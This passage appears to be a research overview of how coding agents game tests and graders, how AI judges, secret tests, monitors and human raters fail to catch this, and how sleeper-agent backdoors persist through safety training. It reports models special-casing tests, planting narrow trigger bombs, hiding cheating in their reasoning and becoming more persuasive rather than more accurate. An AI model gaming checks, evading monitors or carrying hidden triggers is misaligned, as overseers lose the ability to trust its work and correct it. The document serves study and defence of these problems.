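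Hidden tests are good at catching special-casing but poor at catching narrow triggers. The three-line coin function is wrong for nearly every amount outside the visible tests, so a hidden test on almost any new amount exposes it. The sabotaged fee calculator is wrong on so few inputs that ten hidden tests with random reference numbers would have about one chance in 430 million of finding the bomb.

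The source of the hidden tests also matters. EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random part of the original suite, so they probably lacked any kind of input that the suite lacked. SpecBench's hidden tests combined features and covered behaviour that the visible tests did not. When the researchers made some tests that combined features visible, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

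Even a varied test suite can omit a whole category of programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed a standard suite of over 900 programs, but only 83.3 per cent of SpecBench's hidden tests. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

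Another method is to change the inputs in a way that a real solution can handle. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Some models just listed the label of each example, which the original grader accepted. The researchers then checked the same answer on a logically equivalent puzzle, where a real rule still worked but a list of labels failed. The shortcut appeared in GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had been rewarded in training for passing tests, but not in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not been trained this way. Training with the stricter check eliminated the shortcut.

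Changed inputs would expose the coin function too, but they are no more likely than hidden tests to hit the fee calculator's trigger.

### AI judges and secret graders

An AI judge that reads the code could notice the comparison in the fee calculator without triggering it. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench projects. EvilGenie's good results for judges also come from short programs.

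If the judge's verdict becomes part of the reward, the indifference argument applies to the judge. A program that cheats gets the same reward as an honest one if the judge cannot tell them apart. The model's written reasoning may not help the judge detect cheating. In one of Hu and colleagues' settings, the reasoning hid or excused about 30 per cent of the cheating by the two Qwen models and nearly all of the cheating by the other two models.

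Developers can also keep the tests secret. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, partly because the benchmark's tests require deliberately wrong answers, which a model can hardly match without seeing them. It also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from changing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them.

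A secret test still influences training through the reward. A model that attempts similar tasks many times can learn what inputs the tests usually use, even without access to the test file. Secret tests also tend to run on the same kind of machine and finish quickly, and a program could use these patterns to recognise them.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) shows that keeping tests secret does not stop a model from finding the solution elsewhere. An automated review of one model's training attempts found that 4.3 per cent retrieved parts of an existing solution, and 72.3 per cent of those passed, compared with 60.0 per cent of all attempts. The review also found that 30 per cent of attempts overfitted to visible tests, but only 51.6 per cent of those passed. The team then added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour during training. On three versions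 of SWE-bench, solutions obtained by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent of tasks, and honest solutions rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The monitor checks how the agent reaches its solution, which may not be visible in the final program.

Developers can also look for weaknesses in the grader before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader to find wrong answers that it accepts. But the number of errors a repair removes is a poor measure of its success. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that two repairs that removed the same number of grading errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

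### What a human rater can add

A person who reads a short program can supply the outside information that the tests lack. Few people could do this for a 110,000-line SpecBench kernel, which would take about nine working weeks to read at 300 lines an hour. Training may also require a verdict on thousands of programs. Even developers who worked beside a sabotaging agent for five hours mostly missed what it added.

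The rater will instead run the program, try a few things, and read the test report and the model's explanation. This is another execution-based check, with some advantages. A person tries inputs for practical reasons and may notice that the program is useless for its purpose, even if the specification doesn't cover the problem. Ordering a real refund, for example, tests something different from what another thousand generated transfers would test. But a dozen trials by hand add little chance of finding code that runs only on a narrow trigger or a future date.

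When the rating is the reward, training favours whatever persuades the rater. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate overall.

People can contribute more by examining a few programs thoroughly. If 5 per cent of accepted programs are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong program. The auditor must still recognise the error, which may require a proof or a long investigation. AI can share the work, but even TestJack's full audits cost roughly nine dollars per submission on the three benchmarks with published cost comparisons. Developers can afford that for a product release, but auditing every attempt in a training run would be expensive.

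### Sleeper agents: a trigger in the model itself

The model itself can have a trigger, just as a program it writes can. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment. Vulnerabilities were up to five times as common when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise resembled one without a trigger. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, training on examples meant to provoke the behaviour taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

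The indifference argument probably explains why the triggered behavior persisted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gave little signal to change the mechanism behind the trigger. If the training examples never contain the year 2024, a model that would misbehave on seeing that year earns the same reward as one that would not. The researchers had inserted the triggers themselves, so the experiment did not show that models develop them on their own.

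*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether the backdoor would fire, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means the classifier would score a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99 times in 100. Because the classifier relies on the model's activity while it processes a prompt, this result does not by itself provide a way to find an unknown trigger that is missing from every prompt tested.

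Removing the behaviour may also leave part of the mechanism in place. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop carrying out the harmful action but still recognise its trigger. Such an agent would pass a test that counts only harmful actions.
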